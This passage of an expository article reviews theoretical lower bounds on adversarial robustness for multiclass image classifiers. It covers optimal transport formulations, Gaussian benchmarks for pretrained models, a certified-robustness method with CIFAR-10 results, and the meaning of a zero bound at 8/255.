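*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) uses optimal transport to study the multi-class problem, for continuous distributions as well as finite samples. After the adversary has moved each class, the best classifier picks the class with the most probability at each point, and its accuracy is the total of these largest values over all points. The adversary tries to minimize this total by making the classes overlap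 within its budget.

Transport problems with many distributions are generally very hard to compute. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, made the problem manageable by considering only groups of images that the adversary can bring together, which are few at small budgets, and by limiting the size of these groups.

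They also proved a limit on how much the second shortcut, which allows at most two images per group, can lower the bound. Suppose that in the full solution the adversary moves 3% of all the data, 1% from each of three classes, to shared points. The classifier can get only one class right at each such point, so it misclassifies 2% of the data. With at most two images per group, the adversary can pair up the same data and make the classifier misclassify 1.5%. The bound is then too low by at most half a percentage point.

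Two algorithms for computing the bound, an exact linear programme and a faster approximation called Sinkhorn's algorithm, have been run on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They are useful partly because adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and a bound that is quick to compute could show in advance which perturbation budgets are worth trying. Since the bound is often zero, it is better at ruling out budgets that are too large than at choosing among the rest. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this research to loss functions that do more than count errors.

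### Gaussian classes for pretrained models

The theory can also be used to test pretrained models on synthetic Gaussian data. The benchmark SynBench does this by scoring the models' representations. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from its input. Any classifier that uses it is also a classifier of the original input, so it can't beat the optimal robust error of the Gaussian problem. That error is known, which gives a fixed reference point that photographs don't offer. But a network trained on photographs may well discard information that matters only for Gaussian noise patterns, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the network would do badly on real images.

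In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted FARE-4, a robust variant of the image and text model CLIP, to make its representations of real images closer to Gaussian. They then fitted a mean and a covariance matrix to each class. Their classifier assigns a new image to the class with the highest Gaussian density at the image's representation, weighted by how common the class is.

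A formula gives how far, in l2 distance, a representation can move before the classifier's answer might change. For two classes with white noise and equal priors, the classifier is the clean rule, and the formula gives the exact distance from x to the boundary, |μ·x|/‖μ‖₂. With unequal covariance matrices, the formula is more complicated and may understate the safe distance.

To turn this into a guarantee for images, one needs to know how much the network stretches distances. If it stretches them at most L times near a given image, the safe distance for the image is the safe distance for its representation divided by L. (The printed formula applies L to only one of the two terms in the denominator.) On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report the following certified accuracies:

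| l2 budget | Their classifier | Best earlier method in their comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 39.5% |

The gain is large at a budget of 0.5 but almost zero at a budget of 1. The CIFAR-10 comparison also leaves out methods that clean up images with a diffusion model. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the best of these methods certifies 67.0% of images at a budget of 1, compared with 45.7% for the new classifier, but takes about 36 minutes per image instead of 2.7.

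The "certified" safe distance depends on an estimate of L. Emmanouilidis and colleagues get this estimate with CLEVER, which samples points near the image and extrapolates from them. If the estimate is too low, the claimed safe distance is too large. A proof would need a true upper limit on L.

The safe distance follows from the geometry of the classifier, so it holds for any representation. The Gaussian assumption matters for another theorem, which bounds the loss in certified accuracy by √(κ/2) when the real representations are at relative entropy κ from the fitted Gaussians. The theorem guarantees a loss of at most 10 percentage points only if κ is at most 0.02, and it guarantees nothing once κ reaches 2. If a representation had 500 independent coordinates, an average relative entropy of 0.004 per coordinate would bring κ to 2. Accuracy measured directly on test images doesn't depend on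 this theorem.

This work does not establish how far a classifier is from the optimum. Emmanouilidis and colleagues note that the best robust classifier for general Gaussian mixtures is still unknown, and their results cover only l2 attacks.

### A bound of zero at 8/255

Tests of l-infinity defences on CIFAR-10 commonly use a budget of 8/255, about 0.03. Pydi and Jog found a bound of zero for cats and dogs even at five times this budget, and they report very similar results for other pairs of classes. If no two training images from different classes conflict, no larger group can either, so the bound for all ten classes is also zero.

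Because the bound is zero, a defence that fails on 30% of attacked images is 30 percentage points above it, and the gap is always the same as the error rate. The bound does rule out one explanation for the errors, that an attack of this size makes differently labelled training images indistinguishable, since some function classifies all of those images correctly under every allowed attack.

The matching bound does not show whether a learner could find a function that also works on new images. In the earlier Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates, the bound for ten labelled examples would be zero, even though ten were far too few for any method to learn a robust rule.
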